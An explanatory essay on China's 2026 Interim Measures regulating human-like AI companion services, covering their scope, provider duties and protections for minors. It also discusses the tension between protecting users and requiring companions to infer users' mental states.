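China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Article 2 covers services that use AI to offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction that imitates a person's character, ways of thinking and style of communication, according to the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The earlier draft, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), did not require the emotional interaction to be continuing.

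Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the main duties as content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly users. The rules do not cover services without continuing emotional interaction, such as automated customer service. The People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (2026) adds that providers may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour.

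Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* summarises Article 13 as requiring providers to promptly identify and respond to security risks that users face. If those risks include emotional distress, a provider would have to infer something about users' states of mind. A rule that protects people from an AI companion's influence could therefore also require the companion to model them more closely.

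A Chinese proposal would increase this tension. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the measures define their main concepts unclearly and use too simple a standard to decide who is vulnerable. They want the standard to include a person's mental condition. That might protect an isolated adult whom age-based rules would miss, but somebody would first have to find out, or guess, that the adult was unwell.

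The measures appear not to cover an assistant that only compares fares, but they would probably cover a companion that also books trips. Article 2 bases the boundary on emotional interaction, not on how much a service infers. An assistant with a businesslike tone could therefore read ten years of someone's email to estimate θ without falling under these rules.
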